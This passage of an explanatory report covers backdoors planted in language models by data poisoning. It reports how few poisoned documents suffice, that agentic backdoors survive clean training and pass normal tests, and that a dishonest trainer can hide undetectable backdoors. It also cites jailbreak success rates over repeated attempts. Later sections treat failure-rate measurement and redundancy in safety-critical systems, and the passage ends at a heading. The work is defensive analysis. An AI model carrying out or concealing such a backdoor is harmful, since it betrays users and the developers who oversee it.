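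In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how few poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They usually used about 20 tokens of clean text per parameter, so larger models read more, but they also tried half and double that amount for the two smallest sizes. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to make the model write gibberish after a certain phrase, and trained each combination three times with different random seeds.

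The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. Those documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would protect large models because the attacker would need to supply an enormous amount of text. In this experiment, success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on the percentage. Under the formula for averages, a share of 0.00016 percent could cause an error of only about 0.001 s, so the formula is a poor guide to the risk of backdoors.

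Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of a base model. They taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the number of harmless training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

Today's leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, however, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviour more complex than producing gibberish, such as writing insecure code. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data, since someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker must choose the documents first and the developer can then inspect the data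 and the model.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The experiment also left open whether such a backdoor would survive the rest of a developer's training. When Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened it. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the data.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 2 percent of the examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests was enough to make a backdoor trigger work more than 90 percent of the time. Clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, then deactivated the backdoor.

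Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted their backdoor earlier, in the text from which the model first learned language. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which at most 0.1 percent were poisoned. The backdoor survived when they then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest agent carried out the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of the test prompts, compared with 13.1 percent for the smallest. With the other kind, the largest agent did so on 10.5 percent.

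The attack may be less reliable than the 92.7 percent suggests, because a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 tries works. A success rate of 8 percent per try on every prompt would be enough to produce that figure. The highest dose was also about 100 million tokens, some 240 times as much as in the 250 documents, although the largest model remained somewhat vulnerable at about 500,000 tokens. On clean tests, the poisoned models were as capable as unpoisoned ones and almost never misbehaved, so the usual tests did not reveal the backdoor.

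The outcomes may differ because clean preference training dealt directly with how the model responds to harmful requests, which is the behaviour the backdoor affected. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, later training taught the model to use tools but may never have contradicted what the poisoned text had taught it. If so, developers can't count on general training to remove a backdoor whose purpose they don't know.

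### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A dishonest trainer is in a much stronger position than an outsider who can only publish text. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such a trainer can plant backdoors that no feasible test will reveal. Their guarantees of undetectability differ depending on whether users can only query the model or can also inspect it.

The theorem covers every classifier when users can only submit inputs and read the answers. The trainer can produce a backdoored version, and nobody without a secret key can feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original. With the key, the trainer can slightly alter any input to get any desired answer. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which nearly all cryptographers believe.

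Other users have all the network's parameters and its training data. For these users, the theorem covers only two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer. The trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm needs. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as assumed, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one.

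This also limits certificates. Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust networks, and a dishonest trainer can imitate them with backdoored ones in which every input has an adversarial example. A sound, efficient checker never certifies a backdoored network as robust. If it certified the honest networks, it would distinguish them from the backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. It must therefore fail to certify nearly all the honest networks too, even though they are robust.

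Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report a weakness in one of the two results for users with the complete network. People without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples even stronger than those the key provides, so the trainer gains no real advantage. Their own theorem, from July 2026, closes this gap for a class of networks with any number of layers. It has three conditions:

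- The first layer is a fixed random one that greatly reduces the number of values, and training doesn't change it.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, as in digital images.

The backdoor lets its owner change any input substantially while the output stays almost the same. This is the reverse of the usual adversarial example, and it could produce a false match in a system that compares pictures. Without the key, finding any such pair of inputs is infeasible if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers think. New encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers rely on the same assumption.

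Only the random numbers in the first layer differ from honest training, and they differ so little that even unlimited computing power would hardly help a detector. If the layer reduces a million values to a hundred, the best possible test would tell a backdoored network from an honest one about 50.5 percent of the time, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Honest networks of this kind also contain similar pairs of inputs, but nobody knows where they are, so the trainer's advantage is knowing about a weakness that would probably have existed anyway.

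These conditions exclude most networks in use. An ordinary classifier reduces its input to a few labels, so its later layers shrink some distances to nothing. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated the backdoor on a small network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers for comparison. They mention an extension of the 2022 result to a class of language models, but it is far too inefficient for practical use. Undetectable backdoors are a well-founded worry for the large networks that people buy, but they have not yet been proved possible in those models as they are built.

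### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that remove a backdoor whether or not anyone can detect it. The paper compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

A simple case shows the idea. Suppose the right answer for any input x from 0 to 999 is the last three digits of 7x. A network answers correctly on 90 percent of inputs, but its trainer has corrupted the others, including the x that the user cares about. The user proceeds as follows:

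1. Choose a random number u from 0 to 999.
2. Ask the network about u and about the last three digits of x + u.
3. Subtract the answer for u from the other answer, adding 1,000 if the result is negative.
4. Repeat with new random numbers and take the most common result.

Since 7(x + u) − 7u = 7x, the result is right whenever both answers are. Each question on its own is a random input, so it has only a 10 percent chance of being corrupted, and both answers are right at least 80 percent of the time. After 25 repetitions, the most common result is wrong less than one time in a thousand. The trainer can't target x because the user almost never asks about it.

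The method needs no assumption about how the trainer corrupted the network. The network must have good average accuracy, which the user can measure to within roughly a percentage point with about 10,000 labelled examples. The user must also know that the true answers follow a simple rule. In 2024 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such methods work when the answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions, such as shallow decision trees. They also showed that some assumption about the data is unavoidable.

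Even in these cases, the guarantee can be loose. For a linear function of 100 input numbers, if a network is accurate to within 0.001 on most inputs, its cleaned answers are guaranteed only to within 2. Nobody knows a comparable rule for whether a photograph contains a pedestrian, so the method doesn't yet apply to the networks that cause the most concern.

Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input, needs no such rule but protects less. It assumes that the network is right on most inputs near the given one, but a trainer can corrupt its outputs on all of those inputs without noticeably lowering average accuracy. The 2022 paper shows that noise can neutralise a backdoor if the user knows how large the triggering changes are, but a trainer who knows what noise to expect can choose larger changes. Further training by the user doesn't reliably remove backdoors either, because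 the paper describes some that survive it.

### Control over the data and the training

Whoever builds a model can keep poisoned data out more easily than they can remove its effects later. El-Mhamdi and colleagues want developers to authenticate the people who supply data, ideally by giving every person one verifiable digital identity. This would reduce the share of fake users, and the attack with ten 10s and ten −10s would fail if the developer knew which senders were real. However, a real person can still lie, or repeat somebody else's lie in good faith. A single malicious author could also write 250 documents, so developers would also have to limit how much each person contributes.

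Records of where each document came from also let a developer remove everything from a source that turns out to be malicious, then retrain the model. Retraining a large model is expensive, but it doesn't require finding the backdoor in the parameters.

A user worried about a dishonest trainer needs a different safeguard, and could demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training computation correctly. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because the undetectable backdoors hide there. The user could supply these numbers, or several independent servers could generate them together, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues warned that producing such proofs takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proofs also suit only customers who already know which algorithm and data to use, and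 many customers pay a company for that expertise. Even a perfect proof wouldn't protect against poisoned data, because correct training on that data still produces a poisoned model.

### What the user cannot do and the developer can

The theorems about undetectable backdoors concern a user whose model comes from a dishonest trainer. These backdoors pose little threat to an honest developer that generates its own random numbers with sound software, because the secret key exists only if somebody created it. Poisoned data can still plant a backdoor in an honest developer's model, but Goldwasser and colleagues thought in 2022 that such backdoors are probably detectable, because poisoned examples tend to leave statistical traces. A developer can look for those traces in the data and the network, but a user who reaches the model only through a website can't.

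The bound on averages applies to both. A developer who can read every document still can't tell from the content alone which of two conflicting groups is fake. To do better, the developer needs information from outside the data, such as who sent each document, and users rarely have that.

A company that downloads another firm's model and fine-tunes it is a developer to its customers but a user of the original model. The experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning on its own clean data may not protect it. An auditor with access to the training data, the code and the random numbers could check much that customers can't, but the theorems that limit other users also apply to an auditor who receives only the finished network.

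## The residual failure rate and how far it can be measured

A customer who can't inspect a network's training can still test the network and count its failures to estimate the residual failure rate, which is the rate that remains after all planned improvements and safeguards. Engineers compare this rate with the highest rate the application can tolerate, so they need to know that limit and how much testing would show that a system meets it.

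### Errors, failures and safety levels

A network makes an error when its output for an input is wrong. A system has a dangerous failure when its behavior could hurt somebody, such as when it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. Many errors never lead to a dangerous failure, perhaps because the network gets the next image right. *CUBICS* (2026), which describes a method for assessing learned components, uses "performance" for scores such as the share of objects detected, and "reliability" for the probability that a safety-relevant component behaves correctly.

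Engineers state failure rates as the probability of failure per use or the number of failures per hour. They use the per-use rate for a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong, and the hourly rate for a flight control system, which works all the time. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, puts the dividing line between the two at one use a year. If a system handles K inputs an hour and each causes a failure with a small probability p, the failure rate is about K × p per hour.

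IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), grades linked to how rarely a safety function may fail. The instrument maker PR electronics lists these ranges:

| Level | Probability of failure per use | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
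| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Aviation has five levels, from A for functions whose failure would be catastrophic to E for those with no effect on safety. Under the American guidance *AC 25.1309-1*, catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion flight hours on average. Lohn puts level B at about 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, C at 10⁻⁵ and D at 10⁻³. The car standard ISO 26262 has levels A to D, with D the strictest. The level depends on how bad the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could keep control. An airbag that inflates by accident is a level D failure, while the loss of both rear lights is level A. Lohn equates D with roughly 10⁻⁸ failures per hour and A with 10⁻⁶.

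These rates are only a rough guide for software. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that aviation applies numerical targets to hardware, while a program's level determines how rigorously its developers must work. It is also unclear what such rigour achieves. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what following a given SIL's practices proves about the finished system.

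### Ten images a second

In 2020 Lohn compared image classifiers with these levels. At ten images a second, a classifier handles 36 million images in 1,000 hours. To make only one mistake in that time, it needs an accuracy of

1 − 1/36,000,000 ≈ 0.99999997.

Aviation's level D, the least strict level with a numerical limit, allows one failure in 1,000 hours. The least strict level for cars allows one in a million hours. The best classifiers of 2020 had accuracies in the high 80s of percent on ImageNet, or the high 90s if any of five guesses could be correct.

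Later improvements are tiny on this scale. The National Academies put the accuracy of the best vision algorithm of 2025 at 97.0 percent. A classifier with that accuracy would make 1,080 mistakes an hour, about a million times too many. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses the example of a network that detected 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or 95.66 percent.

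Lohn also measured how quickly accuracy falls as inputs become less familiar. He altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, such as blurring, darkening and covering parts of them, at ten strengths each, and tested five networks on them without retraining. Accuracy mostly fell gradually, although the pattern varied with the network and the alteration. Under one kind of blur, it fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off well above chance. Covering many small patches, as falling snow does, lowered accuracy more than covering one large patch of the same total area.

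He found a similar pattern in published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser. On one set of clear readings it got 5.2 percent of words wrong, against 5.8 percent for people. On real noisy recordings it got 21.6 percent wrong, against 11.8 percent for people.

If accuracy falls gradually, engineers can estimate the overall failure rate by measuring the rate in each condition and weighting it by how often the condition occurs. Suppose a system fails once in a million uses in ordinary weather and once in a thousand in heavy snow, and 1 percent of uses are in heavy snow. The overall rate is about 11 in a million, and about nine tenths of the failures happen in heavy snow. Testing only in ordinary weather would underestimate the overall rate by a factor of about 11. Lohn suggests a new kind of safety level that sets an acceptable failure rate for each degree of unfamiliarity.

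### When an error becomes a failure

Lohn's figure of 0.99999997 counts every image the network gets wrong as a system failure, which is usually too strict. Pai analyses an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. A network looks for the sign in twelve successive images, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. The system is allowed to miss a sign in at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.

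If the network misses the sign in 10 percent of images and the misses are independent, the probability of seven or more misses in twelve is

Σ C(12, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. The sum is about 0.00005, a quarter of the permitted rate. A network that is wrong one time in ten can therefore be good enough for this system. To check that its miss rate is close enough to 10 percent, Pai calculates that engineers need about 26,000 independent test images.

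But successive images are not independent, because they show nearly the same scene and the network always gives the same answer to the same image. If all twelve images were practically identical, the network would miss the sign in all of them or none, and the system would fail in 10 percent of cases, 500 times the permitted rate. Even slight dependence can make the system miss its target. If glare hides the sign from the network throughout one taxi operation in a thousand, the system fails at least five times as often as permitted, although the miss rate per image has hardly changed. Pai accepts this, and concludes that engineers may assume independence when they set a requirement for the network but not when they check whether the finished system meets its target.

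Real networks fall somewhere between these extremes. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers on groups of very similar video frames. When a classifier had to be right on every frame in a group, typical accuracy fell by 16 points on one collection and 10 on another. Errors therefore often come and go between frames that look alike to people, which helps a system that combines several frames.

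The pattern of errors can matter more than their number. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, put artificial errors into the perception of a simulated self-driving car. When the car followed another vehicle towards a red light, raising the detection rate above about 75 percent did not reduce collisions further. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short.

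In another scenario, a pedestrian crossed the car's path. The car detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes lost track and treated the person as a new object. As the chance of this approached one half, the car could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and didn't brake. So frequent brief errors were dangerous in this scenario, even though they were fairly harmless in the other.

No single formula converts a network's error rate into a system's failure rate. *The missing link* (2021) does the conversion separately for different conditions, because rain or snow can cause a series of errors. For example, repeated errors about an oncoming car's position can lead to a wrong estimate of its speed and a dangerous left turn. *CUBICS* also treats each component and situation separately, since gathering sound statistics for the whole system may be infeasible.

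### How little a clean test proves

If a system has probability p of failing each independent trial, the chance that it passes n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table lists how much failure-free testing it takes to show that a system meets the upper limit of each SIL.

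| Level | Uses without failure | Hours without failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 300 million (34,000 years) |

Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours of testing, or some 340,000 years. A single failure during the test raises the amount of testing required by more than half. Testing is therefore practical for many systems that act only on demand, but not for those that work continuously and must almost never fail.

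Engineers knew long before deep learning that very low failure rates take too long to measure by testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considered a system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. A system that just met this limit would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take an average of 114 years to produce one.

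They also examined whether developers could extrapolate from the bugs they had already fixed. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes only 1.3 years. Few control systems are like this, and slower systems usually need more time per test.

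Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a system which has run for T hours without failure will run for another t is

T / (T + t).

A system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 10,000 is only 9 percent. The target of one failure in a billion hours is still reasonable, because it gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. A system might meet that target, but nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time.

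These arguments were about conventional software, but they depend only on counting failures, so they apply equally to a network with fixed parameters. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4 software but also says that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### Prior evidence, simulation and copies in service

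A good record with similar products gives engineers some confidence in a system before they test it, but less than one might hope. If all an observer knows is that a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, a formula that Littlewood and Strigini used in 1993 puts the next project's chance of failure at 1/12, or about 8 percent.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) estimates the chance of getting through a stated future period without an accident, which is a more modest goal than estimating a rate per mile. Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure before launch that a car's driving software has no dangerous fault. For the other 10 percent, the method assumes the worst case, in which a fault causes accidents rarely enough to have stayed hidden so far but often enough to cause one soon. Even then, after a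 period without accidents, the chance of getting through another period five times as long is 94 percent.

Two clean months with a fixed number of cars would thus justify operating them for the rest of the year at that level of confidence. If the fleet keeps growing at a steady pace, a clean year justifies only about another year and a half of operation, because more cars will be on the road. The result also depends heavily on the initial confidence. If that is 50 percent instead of 90, a clean year justifies only about ten more weeks at 95 percent confidence.

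It is hard to justify 90 percent confidence that a neural network has no faults when even the best networks make errors on ordinary tests. Bishop and colleagues present the fault-free case because it is simple, but they also allow for a small failure rate. They accept that strong prior confidence is harder to defend for machine learning. The method is more promising for a whole vehicle, because the vehicle's other parts may make the network's errors harmless. *Assessing safety critical systems from operational testing* also finds that this approach supports useful claims only for certain combinations of required reliability and prior belief.

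Simulation can produce far more trials than real use, and it can concentrate on rare events by reaching them in stages. If a dangerous event requires nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before, its probability is one in a billion. A simulator can estimate the chance of each step from a few thousand trials by restarting from the cases that got that far. This is difficult with language models because text doesn't change smoothly, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts the method to them. The paper stresses that finding a failure is different from estimating how likely it is.

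*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small set of test questions to a much larger one. For each test question, it estimates how often the model would give a harmful answer if asked repeatedly. A few questions have much higher rates than the rest, and the highest rate tends to rise predictably as the number of questions grows, so the method can use 1,000 questions to forecast the highest rate among 100,000. The forecasts were accurate for several kinds of harmful behaviour, but they can be sensitive to which questions are in the test.

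These methods estimate the failure rate for an assumed range of inputs, so tests in a simulator without glare can't measure how often glare causes a failure. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point in 2011, when they wrote that faster computers had made much longer tests possible, but the main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the method for checking answers could be trusted.

Products in service provide evidence from real use. A million cars driving two hours a day would accumulate 3 billion hours in about four years. But the public is exposed to the risk while the evidence accumulates. An update can also make the earlier hours less relevant, because retraining a network to fix one fault may change its answers elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that the only way to be confident that a fix has introduced no new fault is to run the program for a long time afterwards.

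### Attackers and repeated attempts

The rule of three assumes that inputs arrive at random in use, as they did in the test. Lohn notes that in ordinary use "the snow will not change the way it falls" to confuse a network. But an attacker can reuse any input that makes the system fail, so a failure that chance would produce once in a billion hours may happen on every attempt. Billions of hours without an attack are therefore almost no evidence of how a system would perform under one.

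An attacker can also simply keep trying. If a defence fails with probability q on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is one in a thousand, the attacker's chance of at least one success reaches 63 percent after 1,000 attempts and 95 percent after about 3,000. The second figure comes from the same calculation as the rule of three, applied to the attacker's attempts instead of the tester's. A defence that would look excellent in a test of a few hundred attacks offers little protection against someone who can automate thousands of them.

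Real attempts are rarely independent. If they had been in Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.5, the 4.7 percent success rate for a single attack would have risen to 38 percent within ten tries and 99 percent within a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6 and 63 percent, which suggests that some targets were much harder to attack than others. But an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than independent attempts would. Defenders should therefore measure the success rate over many adaptive attempts and, where they can, limit how many attempts an attacker gets.

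### One model in many places

Copies of one network give the same answer to the same input, so a condition that makes one fail can make them all fail. Suppose each of 10,000 cars has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping in the road on any given day. On average, one car stops per day. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more cars stop on the same day is about one in ten million. If the failures all have the same cause, the failure rate per car is unchanged, but about once in 27 years all 10,000 cars stop on the same day, which could block a city.

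Most fleets lie between these extremes. If N cars each fail with probability p on a given day, and the correlation between any two cars' failures is r, the variance of the daily number of failures is

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × r].

In a fleet of 10,000, a correlation of 0.01 between failures makes the variance of the number of failures about 100 times as large as it would be if they were independent. Shared causes produce such correlations, as when the San Francisco power cut froze Waymo's cars.

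Correlation also reduces the value of a fleet's experience. A thousand cars that spend a year in one city collect a thousand car-years of driving, but only one year of that city's storms, power cuts and festivals. If an event that stops every car occurs once in ten years on average, the fleet has a 90 percent chance of getting through the year without one. By the rule of three, a year without such an event shows only that they happen less than three times a year. Operating in different places would provide more evidence about these events, which adding cars in the same city would not.

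### What can be shown for a network alone

If a network classifies 100,000 independent test images without an error, the rule of three puts its error rate below 3 in 100,000. At ten images a second, that still allows about one error an hour. The people who label the images also make mistakes, so a test can't reliably measure much lower error rates unless someone checks the labels very carefully.

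For a network that makes one decision at a time, such as one that reads scans, a test of 30,000 cases without a mistake could show a failure rate below about one in 10,000. For one that works continuously, four months of running without a failure could show a rate below one in 1,000 hours. A hundred copies running in varied conditions for the same time could show a rate below one in 100,000 hours, if their failures are independent. Testing the network alone can't feasibly show a rate as low as one in a billion hours. All these figures apply to inputs like those in the test, so they give no assurance against an attacker.

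British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s accepted no claim better than one failure in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, but Littlewood and Strigini emphasised in 2011 that such limits depend on the system and the evidence available. The difficulty of measuring very low failure rates hardly matters for today's image classifiers, because a few hundred images are enough to reveal an error rate of 3 percent. It becomes a problem when engineers claim that the system around the network fails a million times less often than the network.

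## Building a dependable system from a network that sometimes fails

A system can fail much less often than its parts. An airliner with two engines can fly on one, so an engine failure rarely causes a crash. For this to work, the parts must rarely fail together, something must notice or make up for a failure, and whatever takes over must be able to keep people safe. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that neural networks need designs of this kind, because a perfect network seems unlikely.

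Suppose a driverless shuttle carries workers around a factory site, using a neural network to detect obstacles in its camera picture. The network misses 1,000 obstacles in every million, so the shuttle fails to stop for them. The figures in this example are illustrative, but they show how much each safeguard can add and what it depends on.

### Two channels and a common cause

Suppose the shuttle gets a second channel, a different sensor with its own software, which also misses one obstacle in 1,000. The shuttle brakes if either channel reports an obstacle. If the channels fail independently, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. But if 10 percent of each channel's failures have a cause that makes both fail, the probability that both miss is

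0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in ten thousand. Nearly all of this comes from the first term, the common-cause failures. A third channel with the same weakness would hardly help, because it would fail at the same moments. Braking on either channel's report also roughly doubles the number of false alarms.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a similar formula. If two channels each fail with a small probability p and their failures have a correlation of ρ, both fail with a probability of about

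ρp + p².

To get most of the benefit of independence, ρ, the correlation between the channels' failures, must be about as small as p, the probability that each channel fails. Correlation also increases the amount of testing needed. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that it would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images to show directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver's. Testing two independent channels separately would take about 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 raises that to 37 billion.

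Engineers also have to show that the correlation is low, which takes about as much data as testing the two channels together. A target of one joint failure in a million requires around three million trials. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, similarly concluded that at very high levels of reliability, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written versions of a conventional program fail independently. Engineers therefore need another reason to assume independence, such as a physical difference between the channels.

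### Programs by different people

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for the same task, deciding from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked without discussing it, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million inputs.

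Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs failed independently, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

About half the faults involved more than one program. For instance, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if they form an angle of 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer remembered only one of these cases. One of their programs failed on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who work separately make mistakes in the same places.

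Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that some of them had misdescribed it. The original paper said that redundant programs may be less reliable than a calculation that assumes the programs fail independently would suggest. It didn't say that they are useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

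Voting still made failures about three times rarer. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. More than two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, a vote of three would have failed on only about 0.3 inputs on average, making failures more than a thousand times rarer than with a single program.

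### How often networks make the same mistakes

Neural networks share mistakes even more. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small image classifiers on handwritten letters and on CIFAR-10. When both networks learned from the same pictures, the correlation between their errors was between 0.71 and 0.74, and using different designs made almost no difference. Giving each network different training pictures lowered the correlation to between 0.57 and 0.66, and a special training method could lower it to zero, but both approaches made the networks less accurate.

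If the shuttle's second channel were another network looking at the same camera picture, and the two networks' errors had a correlation of 0.6, the shuttle would still fail to stop for about 600 obstacles in a million. However, these small classifiers had error rates of 9 to 34 percent, and the correlation may be different for networks that are wrong only once in a thousand.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested object detectors on pictures from a driving simulator. One detector was wrong on an average of 19.4 percent of objects, counting both misses and false alarms. When they added four detectors of other designs, all five were wrong together on only 4.4 percent. Using the first detector on five camera views instead lowered the figure to 9.7 percent, so different designs helped more than different viewpoints.

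The 4.4 percent is the best that any voting rule could achieve, and real rules did much worse. A correct answer from one detector is of little use if the system has no way to identify it. On the standard score for object detection, where 1 is perfect, the best single detector scored 0.588. The three voting rules that combined all five detectors scored between 0.410 and 0.563. A majority rule for four detectors scored 0.609, slightly better than the best single detector.

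The same problem affects language models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of them, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. When channels fail together, different wrong answers at least reveal an error, so, as *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) notes, it also matters whether they fail identically.

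Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a second model may catch a smaller share of them.

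### Different kinds of sensor

Physical differences between sensors are a better reason to expect their errors to be independent. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that some pairs of sensors have completely uncorrelated errors. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has trouble with the weather but not with metal. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, but the camera misses real objects while the lidar detects ones that aren't there.

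This benefit depends on how engineers connect the sensors. A common design combines camera, radar and lidar data into one picture of the surroundings. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) objects that the sensors are then no longer independent, because mud on the camera lens may cause software that relies on all three to misread the scene. If each channel can detect obstacles by itself, the mud disables only one of them.

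Separate channels can fail from the same cause. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort sensor faults by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. Temperature changes can shift the calibration of both lidar and radar, and data from different sensors can fall out of sync. Possenti and colleagues also provide software that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded data, so engineers can check which ones affect several channels. A claim based on redundancy needs this analysis, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) says engineers must either verify independence or include the dependence in their statistics.

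Suppose the shuttle's second channel uses radar, and 10 percent of each channel's failures have a common cause. The shuttle now fails to stop for about 101 obstacles in a million: 100 because of common causes and one by coincidence. Say 50 of the 100 happen in heavy snow, which covers both sensors. Another 30 involve people who step out from behind parked lorries, where neither sensor can detect them. The last 20 come from a faulty clock or a bent bracket that both sensors share.

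### Restricting where the system works

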